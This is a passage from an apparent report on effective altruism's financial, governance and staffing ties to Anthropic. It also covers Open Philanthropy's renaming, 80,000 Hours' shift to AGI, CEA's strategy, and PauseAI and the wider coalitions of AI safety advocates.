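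Outsiders can't confirm the holding from the latest available tax filing of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. The filing reports $10.1 billion in assets and lists hundreds of public companies by name, but it groups private investments into general categories and doesn't name Anthropic. This is ordinary accounting, and Moskovitz has been open about the shares, but the public has to rely on him and Forbes for the size of the holding.

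EA investors now account for a tiny share of the money Anthropic has raised. The company had raised $141 billion by June 2026, so FTX's $500 million was about a third of 1 percent, and its largest backers are now technology companies and venture capital firms. But early money matters more than later money, because a start-up that can't pay for computing power in its first two years doesn't survive to its fifth. Some effective altruists think Anthropic would not have become a frontier lab without these investors, and some of them mean this as a criticism.

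### The trustees

In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that Anthropic's founders were giving up control of the board to a group of outside experts whose financial benefit from the company's success would be limited. The group became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold a special class of stock that lets them elect most of the directors.

In March 2025, three of the trustees had EA connections of different strengths. Zach Robinson was the chief executive of CEA. Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, had been a managing director at GiveWell and had spoken at several EA conferences. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had supported for years. One commenter on the Forum objected that Bahl had worked in global health before EA existed, and that a charity doesn't become Catholic by taking money from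 Catholic donors. After checking, the commenter conceded that Open Philanthropy seemed to have been Evidence Action's main funder for many years, which made the link stronger than they had thought.

Trustees serve limited terms, as RAND's Jason Matheny did, so this list may have changed since the Forum discussed it.

The trust is also weaker than its admirers or critics tend to assume. thezvi explains that, under the prospectus, a single share that the founders control together carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. Employees, whether or not they are effective altruists, also get votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

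thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A post on the EA Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, goes further, arguing that the trust is weak and opaque, that investors have too much influence, and that at least one director it appointed has no visible focus on existential risk. Some effective altruists therefore complain that Anthropic's overseers aren't concerned enough with existential risk, the movement's main worry, even as conservatives complain that those overseers are effective altruists.

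### The charge of evasion

The Forum post that began the dispute, in the spring of 2025, accused Anthropic of not being "consistently candid" about EA, a phrase the OpenAI board had used about Altman. Its author listed most of the ties described above. The author accepted that the Amodeis were free not to call themselves effective altruists and that the company had no duty to present itself as an EA organization, but thought it dishonest to suggest that there was little connection. In the author's view, someone who knew nothing about Anthropic might conclude from Askell's words that it was like Google, where you could bump into an effective altruist in the cafeteria. Many later arguments have missed this distinction between declining the label and playing down the connection.

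The author suggested that Anthropic simply say that many of its people are motivated by EA principles. An evasive answer to an easy question made the author less confident that the company would answer a hard one honestly. This matters more for Anthropic than for most companies, because its claim to public trust depends heavily on what it reports about the risks of its own products.

Only Daniela Amodei can say whether she identifies with the terminology of effective altruism (EA), and nothing contradicts her answer that she doesn't. Her description of the term as outdated is odd, since the Centre for Effective Altruism and its conferences were still using it. She may have meant that EA was no longer the movement she knew in her twenties, and many former members would agree.

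Critics focused on her claim that she was "not the expert." One defender pointed out that marrying an expert doesn't make someone an expert, but a commenter then found the couple's 2017 wedding page, where they wrote that they were "both excited about effective altruism" and gave a one-line definition of it. Several people thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page. One of them, who had tried to fill senior jobs at EA organizations, said that candidates had turned these jobs down for fear that people on the Forum would scrutinize their private lives. Others replied that someone who runs a company that could change the world should expect less privacy, at least on a subject she has chosen to speak about.

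The page shows that she knew what effective altruism was in 2017 and liked it. It doesn't show what she believed in 2025, and "expert" can mean different things. But Wired's readers needed to know whether she was familiar with the movement, and her answer misleadingly suggested that she wasn't.

Defenders also said that a journalist had picked 44 words from two interviews, and that people misspeak. The article had just described the company's links to EA investors, so few readers would have been deceived. These points are a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic had a policy of concealment, since a couple of remarks are weak evidence of one. They do little to defend the remarks themselves, because readers learned about the links from the reporter.

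Another commenter didn't see why anyone was surprised by the answer. Anthropic was then worth about $61.5 billion, and the commenter argued that executives of companies that size nearly always talk this way. Some effective altruists seemed to believe that shared values would protect people against the influence of money and power, and in the commenter's view they should have stopped believing this after FTX. The commenter wasn't excusing the answer. If anything, the argument is more worrying than the original post, because it implies that Anthropic will become less candid on other subjects as it grows.

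### Overlap and distance

Daniela Amodei's comparison with a political ideology is a much better answer than the one she gave Wired. People can share most of a party's opinions without joining it, and by making the comparison she acknowledges the overlap. It works well for ideas. The first of Anthropic's stated values was to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which a longtermist could have written, but so could many people who have never heard of longtermism.

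It works less well for money and staff. If a politician said she merely overlapped with a movement, voters would also want to know if its main donors had paid for her first campaign and the head of its central organization had helped choose her advisers. Those facts don't depend on what she believes.

One writer on the Forum thought that the distance was good for EA too. Bankman-Fried had talked about the movement constantly when it helped his image, and several effective altruists had privately worried that he was becoming a liability to it. If EA tied its reputation to Anthropic, a scandal at the company would damage the movement a second time. Charities are generally wary of lending their names to big companies for the same reason. The writer didn't think this justified misleading anyone, and had mixed feelings about the Wired quotations. Someone replied that Anthropic would create the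 same distance with fewer downsides by saying directly that there has been some overlap, that EA is mostly a nice philosophy, and that it isn't what guides the company.

Many effective altruists also want distance from Anthropic. Much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people connected with EA, who think that racing to build more powerful AI makes the danger worse. One commenter wanted the movement's organizations to keep Anthropic out of their conferences, remove its vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board and refuse joint research that might make the company look safer than it is. Another doubted that a movement with no central authority could make such pronouncements. These critics share the movement's ideas but have used them to reach the opposite conclusion from Carlsmith's, which is evidence against the idea that EA and Anthropic share a single interest.

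The best argument for candour about these ties is that they create conflicts of interest, and it applies to the movement as much as to the company. If effective altruists expect people who share their goals to give away billions of dollars in Anthropic shares, they have a reason to go easy on Anthropic, be harder on OpenAI and favour rules that suit Anthropic. Even if none of them does so, a congressional aide who learns of the shares can reasonably discount what they say about AI policy. The commenter who made this argument compared asking effective altruists about Anthropic to asking them for an impartial opinion of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, except that they aren't trying to regulate anything Asana makes. Admitting the ties wouldn't remove the conflict, but it would let people take it into account.

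### The prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. American companies have to warn investors about anything that could hurt the value of their shares, and by October, EA had become a political liability. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic devotes 93 pages to risks to investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Dario Amodei's reputation is among them.

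Anthropic warns investors that its executives' positions, values and statements have drawn criticism from influential politicians, industry figures and regulators. It lists possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and trouble over employees' visas. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, notes that the warning doesn't name Trump. Newsbeast's summary doesn't mention effective altruism, though "values" is broad enough to cover attacks on Amodei as an effective altruist.

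Anthropic describes its motives in terms of a mission. The founders call it "a deeply values-driven organization" in their letter to investors. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the capitalized phrase "Company Purpose", which means developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. The company declined to answer the newspaper's questions, citing rules that restrict what a firm can say around a share sale. Those rules may explain some of its silence in the autumn, but they don't explain the answers it gave in 2025.

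Anthropic's warnings include "existential" risk, but thezvi complains that the company mentions it only briefly and plays down both the danger and how much it would sacrifice for safety. thezvi thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors.

Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares to match donations that its employees had pledged by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting. The company matches each share given by longer-serving employees with three of its own, and each share given by newer staff with one. The employees choose the charities, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that organizations linked to EA and AI safety will get much of the money.

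## Open Philanthropy's new name and 80,000 Hours' turn to AI

Much of the money that Anthropic's staff give away may pass through Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), it is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and is likely to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes, along with the OpenAI Foundation. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Eight months earlier, 80,000 Hours, the EA careers adviser, had stopped producing most of its work on topics other than AI but kept its name. Open Philanthropy's new name changed much less than 80,000 Hours' turn to AI did, though either decision could look like a step away from EA.

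### Why Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's communications director explained the change in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). For most of its history, Open Philanthropy had worked mainly for Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It began serious work with other donors in 2024, when a dozen partners committed more than $125 million to a fund for reducing lead poisoning in poor countries. A $120 million fund for economic growth followed in 2025. But outsiders still thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same organization, so potential donors could easily have thought Open Philanthropy didn't need their money.

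The old name also confused people. Journalists came to meetings believing that Open Philanthropy was part of OpenAI, and some grant seekers mixed it up with the Open Society Foundations. The word "open" no longer fitted very well either. When the founders chose it in 2014, it referred partly to the organization's unusual transparency. Staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote about the possible drawbacks of people they had just hired, but they couldn't keep that up as the organization grew.

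The leadership team met in February 2025 and agreed to look for a better name, but to keep the old one if they found nothing they loved. A naming agency then proposed "Coefficient". In algebra, a coefficient is a number that multiplies the term next to it, and the staff also liked that "co" suggests collaboration and "efficient" suggests cost-effectiveness.

Coefficient Giving says much has stayed the same. Its mission is still to help others as much as it can with the resources it has. It picks causes that are important, neglected by other donors and open to progress, cares about farm animals, and holds that people matter equally wherever they were born. (Good Ventures also plans to increase its giving.) Nearly all of this is recognizable from CEA's definition of effective altruism.

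But the words "effective altruism" don't appear in that post, in the press release, or in the essay by the chief executive, Alexander Berger, that Coefficient Giving (2025) published the same day. Berger writes instead about "effective giving". On the EA Forum, though, a Coefficient Giving staff member asked whether the funder's relationship with EA had changed and answered, "Nope." The organization would keep funding groups such as CEA, and it would make its EA community grants through two of its new funds, one for global health and the other for global catastrophes.

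So donors and journalists read an account that left EA out, and effective altruists read one that reassured them. The two versions don't conflict, and organizations often write differently for different audiences. But the difference suggests that the communications staff expected effective altruists to ask about EA and thought new donors didn't need to hear about it.

### How far the new name was a step away from EA

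In Vox's *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), the interviewer called Open Philanthropy "inescapably associated" with effective altruism but attributed the name change to its move from one main donor to many. Berger said the new name wasn't meant to solve a problem. He said the founders had always wanted to help other people in Moskovitz and Tuna's position, and had spent a decade getting good enough to do it.

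Readers of the EA Forum mostly argued about the word "Coefficient". Several found it nerdy and hard to remember, and one noted that most people don't know what a coefficient is. Another thought that EA organizations change their names far too often and lose a lot of money and recognition by doing so. Others debated whether to shorten the name to "CoGi" or "co-eff". These readers had spent that spring arguing over whether Anthropic's leaders were hiding their ties to the movement, and they would have been quick to complain if they had thought their largest funder was doing the same.

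Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving probably wasn't a move away from effective altruism (EA), since the old name never mentioned it. The funder kept its ideas, and the team that had funded work on catastrophic risks and the EA community kept its members and tasks, although its grants now come from two funds. In the month of the change, Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety group it had helped to start.

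Open Philanthropy may have changed its name because Politico's 2023 articles had made the old one shorthand in Washington for secret influence. A funder might not admit to that motive, but the only evidence for it is the timing. The title of Berger's essay, "Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving", counts against it, because it ties the new name to the old one.

Coefficient's sources of money did change, though less than the announcement implies. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre that studies philanthropy, that donors other than her and her husband gave over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025. Berger told Smith that the organization was then about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation, which he said spends $8 billion to $10 billion a year, so the other donors supplied roughly a fifth to a quarter of Coefficient's total. Some future donors will be Anthropic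 employees who are effective altruists, so having more donors need not weaken the connection to EA.

Taking other people's money affects how Coefficient ranks causes. Partners can now give to a single fund. If Coefficient's staff think the next $10 million would do the most good for farm animals, but a new partner cares only about lead poisoning, the partner's money goes to lead. Coefficient Giving told the Forum that it was comfortable with partners' choices departing somewhat from what it considers best. This is a small concession to donors' tastes, though Berger says the organization exists partly because most donors follow their own tastes.

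The new website may also make the funder harder to examine. The old site had one central database of grants, while each fund now has its own page of "featured" grants. A partial list is less useful for tracing where the money went, and journalists and critics have relied on grant records more than on any other evidence of EA's influence.

Berger's clearest statement about EA came in September 2026, when Smith asked him about the label. He said it had "a lot of baggage" and that its reputation had taken many hits. He also said that the movement's goal was close to the core of what Coefficient does, that many of his staff come from elsewhere (he mentioned vaccine developers), and that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure." He was openly distancing himself somewhat from the name, but hardly at all from the rest of EA. People on the Forum had wanted a very similar answer from Anthropic.

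### 80,000 Hours keeps its name and changes its work

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but it also researched careers in global health, animal welfare, nuclear security and much else. On 20 March 2025, its chief executive announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

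Niel Bowerman argued that AI companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of his colleagues would have guessed five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms that would govern it, he said, so people who started work soon could still influence them, and 80,000 Hours was well placed to find such people. He based the date on public forecasts, an analysis of the limits on training larger models, and the opinions of people inside the AI companies. He called the date "far from guaranteed" and the strategy a bet that might not pay off.

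80,000 Hours kept its old articles online but stopped writing new ones on topics unrelated to AI. It continued to list jobs outside AI but set a higher bar for them. It would do almost no research on careers outside AI and put less effort into building the EA community. Staff would judge each new project by how much it helped AI go better. They could still approve an article on engineered pathogens, because AI may make such pathogens easier to create, but almost certainly not one on malaria.

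Bowerman also said that EA values still mattered. He said that 80,000 Hours had used them to make this decision, and that its readers would need them too, especially in jobs where a well-meaning person can do a lot of harm, such as those at AI companies.

The turn to AI changed 80,000 Hours' language modestly. Arden Koehler, who runs the website, told worried readers that its framing might "emphasise EA style thinking a little less", though the staff hadn't decided. She had dropped a planned update to the site's article on building effective altruism, and some links that used to lead to the EA community might lead to the AI safety community instead. But the site would still link to the EA Forum, advertise EA conferences and explain its concern about AI in terms of impartiality and the number of people affected. Koehler guessed that 80,000 Hours would bring at least slightly fewer people into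 EA. She added that growing the movement had never been one of its targets, only a side effect of helping people find useful careers.

80,000 Hours did nearly the opposite of what Coefficient Giving did. It kept its label, disclaimed nothing, and drew its reasoning from the movement. A search for changed names would miss its turn to AI, yet a student who cared about poverty lost more from that decision than from anything Coefficient did.

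Many effective altruists were unhappy. The most popular comment under the announcement came from someone who found the new direction exciting but was "deeply saddened". She wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work as a separate organization under a new name and keep a smaller version of the old service, because she thought no newcomer could quickly replace thirteen years of public trust and search rankings. A staff member replied that they had considered a separate website and might yet build one, but that the question was how to use the people and site they already had, and the existing site didn't convey how urgent they believed the problem to be.

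Another critic, who worked on AI full-time and accepted most of longtermism, thought that central EA organizations shouldn't commit entirely to one cause when the ranking of causes is so uncertain. AI progress had sped up, but it wasn't obvious to him that the danger had grown with it. He also pointed to survey results in which about 30 percent of effective altruists said they would never have joined if the movement hadn't worked on their favourite cause. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink but thought the change was still worthwhile, since some careers do far more good than others and the choice of cause is a large part of the reason.

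University groups had to decide whether to keep referring students to 80,000 Hours. Organizers at the University of Chicago had ended their introductory course by asking students to sign up for individual advice from 80,000 Hours, but one organizer now expected to stop doing so. Another commenter said that sending students there would feel like a "bait and switch" because everything there led to AI.

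Neel Nanda disagreed, writing that if 80,000 Hours had strong views about where its advice should lead, it was far better to say so than to give "the mere appearance of openness". Someone replied that an adviser can hold a strong opinion and still help a client reach a different one, as most therapists try to do, and that nobody calls therapists dishonest for it. Nanda is right that advisers should disclose strong views, but his argument doesn't settle how hard they should steer their clients, which was what the organizers objected to.

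### The Centre for Effective Altruism and "principles first"

CEA had already decided the other way. Its new chief executive, Zach Robinson, who was later one of the Anthropic trustees discussed on the Forum, announced that it would put EA's principles ahead of any cause. "EA is not AI safety," he wrote in Robinson (2024), in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*, and he said the same of longtermism and of effective giving. He named four principles:

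- Scope sensitivity: saving a thousand lives matters much more than saving ten.
- Scout mindset: people should try to find out what is true, even when it counts against their own side.
- Impartiality: help should go to those who need it most, not to those who are nearby or familiar.
- Recognition of tradeoffs: time and money are limited, so people have to choose.

Robinson mainly argues that such a community can change its mind. People who learned only that AI is dangerous may be badly prepared for new problems, such as how to treat AI systems if they turn out to have feelings. People from different causes also learn from each other. For instance, AI safety advocates have asked animal welfare campaigners how to persuade companies to adopt voluntary standards.

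Robinson used his own career as evidence. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but Robinson thought it was a delusion of privileged technology workers. He then joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help people as much as he could, and he changed his mind after many hours of talking with colleagues who worried about AI. They were often vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor, which showed him that their worry about AI wasn't selfish. His case is a good counterexample to the idea that the argument from present lives is always more persuasive, though nobody knows how many people resemble Robinson and how many resemble the engineers who would have left if someone had mentioned veganism.

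He conceded a lot to the other side. Focusing on a single cause lets people build expertise and contacts faster. In a community that spans several causes, an AI researcher's misconduct can hurt the reputation of someone campaigning for hens. After FTX this was a real worry, and it is probably the best reason for AI safety groups to stand apart from EA even if they agree with all four principles.

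In practice, CEA was less neutral than the slogan suggested. At its large conferences in 2023, a third of the main-stage sessions dealt with no particular cause. Of the rest, 64 percent were about existential risk, 21 percent about global health and 15 percent about animals, so existential risk accounted for about 43 percent of all main-stage sessions. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other cause.

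Robinson gave two reasons. Most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risks team, and he thought it would be wrong to spend it on, for example, a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also tended to defer to experienced people in EA organizations, who mostly prioritize existential risk, and it invited these same people to the meetings where it asked for opinions. Robinson worried that this was an echo chamber. He wanted more varied funding so that the budget would better match the principles.

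When 80,000 Hours announced its change seven months later, Robinson's chief of staff wrote that Bowerman's team was putting EA principles into practice by acting on new information, even if CEA might disagree about details, and that CEA would try to fill some of the gaps. Principles-first and AI-first approaches can be compatible in this sense, provided that somebody keeps doing the principles-first work. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (hbesceli, 2026) supports the principles-first policy but argues that CEA has made it too much about growth, while the movement may have become more ideological and less interested in the truth.

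### The complaint that EA is losing its soul

Matt Reardon wrote the best-known protest against these changes, *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*. He thinks that people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, and that the leading organizations are doing the same. He says they act as if they no longer need EA now that it has pointed them to the right problem. He thought 80,000 Hours was the clearest example, because comparing causes had been central to EA and the organization now seemed to be declaring the comparison finished.

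Reardon illustrates the result with a retreat for about 25 members of a former EA group that had taken a neutral name and kept the same causes. He would have expected about 70 percent of them to be vegetarian, but he found three or four. The attendees responded to a talk on earning to give with polite confusion. Reardon says he fictionalized this scene, so it isn't evidence of how many groups have changed. His firmer example is BlueDot, which runs popular introductory courses on AI safety. He says its most accessible reading on AI risk covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before anything catastrophic, and that he had met graduates who seemed not to know that existential risk was a concern at all.

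Reardon concedes that many people who drop the EA name are making no mistake, and that some aren't even harming EA's ideas. Labels can make alliances harder, and effective altruists have always believed that insisting on moral purity can sacrifice too much. He objects when people go beyond not mentioning EA and disparage it. He argues that anyone clever will notice the link between EA and worries about AI, so safety advocates who disparage the movement also discredit their own cause. This argument holds only if the audience sees the link, and it fails for people who got their worries from somewhere else, as Yudkowsky's early readers did.

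His deeper fear is about what happens to people who moderate their message. A safety group takes up smaller, more respectable questions to gain influence that it means to use later to prevent extinction. Reardon compares its staff to a young politician who compromises for the sake of future power and retires without ever using it. One reader suggested several ways this could happen. A group might always see more influence to gain and never decide that the time had come to use it. It might hire outside experts who gradually change its priorities until the original staff leave. Or its staff might start wanting the approval of their new colleagues in government, who are not impressed by frugality or by talk of extinction. The reader guessed that this last one was the most common.

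Nobody has measured any of these, and Reardon himself says that things haven't reached a crisis. The worry about outsiders also depends on their jobs. A vaccine developer at Coefficient Giving can be indifferent to EA without affecting which causes the funder picks, but a new head of strategy at a small AI policy group could change everything it works on.

Koehler shared several of his worries but thought he was wrong about 80,000 Hours. She replied that everyone who wants to do good has to aim at something more specific. 80,000 Hours used to aim at changing people's careers and now aims at helping AGI go well, and she said it values both for the same reason. She also said the analysis wasn't finished. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks on which AI problem was the most pressing, and the staff had argued about whether people should worry more about coups carried out with AI, AI systems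 that escape control, or the welfare of AI systems themselves. Her team's strategy still included teaching readers to think impartially and at scale, even though this made the website more complicated and lost it some visitors. She feared that people would otherwise take any job with "AI safety" in the title without asking whether it helped.

This is good evidence that EA ideas still guide 80,000 Hours in private. Someone trained in EA asks almost automatically whether the welfare of software is a higher priority than the risk of a coup, which an ordinary AI safety group has little reason to ask. It is weaker evidence about what a new reader of the website learns, which was Reardon's main concern. He answered that an organization has to lead with either its method or its conclusion, and he doubted that even Koehler could do both. He said nearly everyone in EA was now rushing to lead with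 the conclusion.

Bowerman promised to work out which signs would show that the new strategy was failing, and to review its goals after 2025. If 80,000 Hours would return to other causes once those signs appeared, then AI is its current answer to the question of how to do the most good, but if no plausible evidence could lead it to do so, Reardon is right that it has stopped asking. Reardon has started a project to revive local EA groups that meet in person.

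## PauseAI, Humans First and allies outside effective altruism

Reardon fears that people who drop the EA name will also water down what they say about AI. Holly Elmore dropped the name because she thought effective altruists had already watered down their message. She runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international pause on developing more powerful AI and holds protests outside the companies that build it. Other advocates have avoided mentioning EA so that they could work with trade unions, churches and Trump supporters.

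### Why Holly Elmore left

Elmore organized effective altruists at Harvard, where she earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology, and then worked at Rethink Priorities, which surveyed the movement after FTX failed. *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread she began on the EA Forum in 2022, records her departure. In December 2022 she asked members not to "tear down EA as an institution" over Bankman-Fried's fraud. In February 2024 she still called herself an effective altruist but insisted that PauseAI US wasn't an EA organization and didn't need the movement's approval. By June 2025 she was writing about her "former community". The trauma argument doesn't fit her, since she defended EA when that was most embarrassing and left over strategy.

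She explained her reasons in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, posted around the end of 2025. She says campaigning for a pause forced her to quit her job and eventually to give up a community she loved. In 2023, Open Philanthropy refused to explore a pause, either as a policy or as a cause for advocacy, and many effective altruists followed its lead.

Elmore believes effective altruists reject a pause mostly because campaigning for one would make them lose their reputation with AI companies and their access to them. She says they find simple slogans careless, and that technical research has the highest status and is what many of them trained for. She also says they treat a campaign as a failure unless it wins a complete international pause, whereas she thinks even a small shift in public opinion helps weaker safety measures too. She complains most bitterly that they stayed away from her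 protests and then cited the small crowds as a reason to dismiss her.

She also says that Open Philanthropy lied to her about its reasons and was really serving Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic, but Elmore gives no evidence that it affected the decision. Open Philanthropy may have had a general preference for research over advocacy, in which case it would have turned her down whoever owned shares in Anthropic. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for laws against catastrophic AI risks, blamed its closure partly on funders. It said they favoured research and set the bar for advocacy unreasonably high, though it also admitted to hiring mistakes.

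### What effective altruists replied

Some readers strongly agreed with Elmore's June 2025 post, in which she accused the movement of having a "courage problem". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, said he had struggled with courage himself at OpenAI, and that the companies had made it "cool to race forward". Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with AI companies when he thinks it improves safety, said the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. Chris Leong agreed that many people lacked courage, especially in AI governance, but thought that shouting at them without a clear plan would only cause strife.

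The most substantial objection came from a user called Denkenberger, who guessed that most effective altruists oppose a pause because they think it would increase the danger, at least for now, and that most of them also dislike the race between AI companies. He cited Carl Shulman, co-author of the cost-benefit analysis of catastrophe prevention. Elmore answered that Shulman had told her he opposed only a pause by a single country or company. Denkenberger then quoted Shulman at length, and the quotation mostly supports Denkenberger. Shulman was open to a binding international agreement, but he thought an early pause would use up political capital that would be worth more later, which is a reason that doesn't depend on being afraid of anyone.

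The replies to her later post were cooler. One commenter thought the two sides disagreed only about a few uncertain questions, such as how the public would receive a pause movement and how much useful safety work people can do inside the companies. Elmore said the disagreement was more basic, because effective altruists assume from the start that AI safety means staying on good terms with the labs. Another commenter pointed out that PauseAI had done very well in the Forum's donation vote the year before, and that many of her posts were popular there. She accepted that younger and less involved readers liked the idea of a pause, and blamed the core community in the San Francisco Bay Area.

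Elmore sometimes got angry at the wrong people. She accused one critic of threatening to stop caring about AI risk because she had made him uncomfortable. Someone else then explained that the critic had worked with a member of her team on a project arguing for grassroots lobbying. PauseAI was also mistakenly blamed for a protest at which someone interrupted a talk by CEA's chief executive and called him a murderer. The commenter who had blamed it later corrected the mistake, as the protesters came from a different group, Stop AI. Elmore said she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI for wanting to break the law.

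An earlier dispute shows the kind of oversight Elmore was trying to escape. In February 2024 she led a protest at OpenAI after the company changed its rules on military use. Her press release wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out its founding principles, rather than its usage policy. She corrected the error and told the other protesters. Mikhail Samin, who attended, argued that the final wording was still misleading, since OpenAI was only helping the Pentagon's research agency with cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. He wanted the EA community to create a mechanism to prevent such errors. Elmore replied that her group would not submit to one. She was right that EA had no authority over PauseAI US, but Samin's complaint about accuracy would apply to any campaign, inside or outside EA.

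Elmore gained the freedom to recruit anyone. PauseAI welcomes illustrators who feel robbed by AI companies and people who fear for their jobs, and she says effective altruists would consider these the wrong reasons for wanting a pause. She gave up colleagues, friends and probably some volunteers, though these losses are harder to measure. Her group had three staff and a budget of about $440,000 when she wrote, and she hoped to raise $1 million in 2026.

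PauseAI US still gets some of its money from funders close to EA. She names the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation by a student newspaper, describes Jaan Tallinn as the founder and current leader of both. It is wrong about who leads FLI, since the physicist Max Tegmark is the chair. Tallinn has still been an important donor in this field since at least 2011, so PauseAI US has fully dropped its association with EA in name but has only partly cut its financial ties.

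Leaving EA has not stopped outsiders from associating Elmore with neighbouring communities. In an October 2026 interview with Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she complained that Yudkowsky's public behaviour was damaging the cause's reputation and making her work harder.

### AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers have objected to EA's influence on AI safety for longer than any other group. They study harms that AI is already causing, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. Timnit Gebru, the best known of them, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. In a November 2022 Wired essay, weeks after FTX collapsed, she argued that EA donors were funding a dangerous kind of AI safety. In her view, they had helped to fund the race towards artificial general intelligence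 in the name of saving humanity, while the people harmed by existing systems got little attention.

An early attempt to include these researchers went badly. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and cited Gebru's paper in support. Gebru and her co-authors publicly rejected the letter, saying it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were doing to workers and the public now. They agreed that AI companies needed restraint, but thought the letter's reasons were part of the problem.

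The two camps have since cooperated on some specific measures. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a prominent critic of the AI industry, signed a declaration that FLI organized in March 2026. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists some of the declaration's demands, including labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. An ethics researcher can support both without believing that AI might kill everyone. But in September 2026, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* still described the ethics camp as wanting society to deal with present harms, and said some of its members see talk of extinction as a distraction.

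Safety advocates have had the opposite worry, that if they took up everyday concerns, any resulting law would leave out extinction, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, told Transformer that people's current worries don't mean "that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films.

### Unions, churches and parents

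FLI has done the most to bring in groups with no history in the field. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as they had the 2023 extinction statement. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed. The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one. They could endorse the earlier call for governments to treat a risk as a priority without changing anything, but the new statement called for a ban on what their companies were trying to build.

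Like the 2023 statement, it did not require signatories to share a philosophy. A Christian who thinks superintelligence would usurp God and a computer scientist who expects humans to lose control of it can both support the ban.

FLI then set out to produce a longer text. In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarizes reporting by The Verge. FLI had invited technology executives to its best-known earlier conference, in 2017, but deliberately excluded them from this one. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI released on 4 March. Its backers include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (America's main federation of unions), the American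 Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE! and PauseAI.

The declaration has 34 principles, and its conditions for building superintelligence are almost word for word those in the October 2025 statement. Most of the rest covers things a teacher or pastor already cares about. The preamble, as reproduced in *Say No To Reckless AI*, warns about threats to "childhood and family, faith, and community". In FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) wrote of a backlash against "Silicon Valley overreach".

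The teachers' union had reached similar positions without help from AI safety researchers. Its president, Randi Weingarten, helped draft the declaration and found that it resembled the union's own rules for AI in schools. "We've been on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it," she said, according to AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*. She had also spent months talking to Tegmark, so she knew whom she was dealing with. FLI had formally endorsed CEA's definition of effective altruism by 2019, and because it published the declaration under its own name, critics could hold that endorsement against the declaration.

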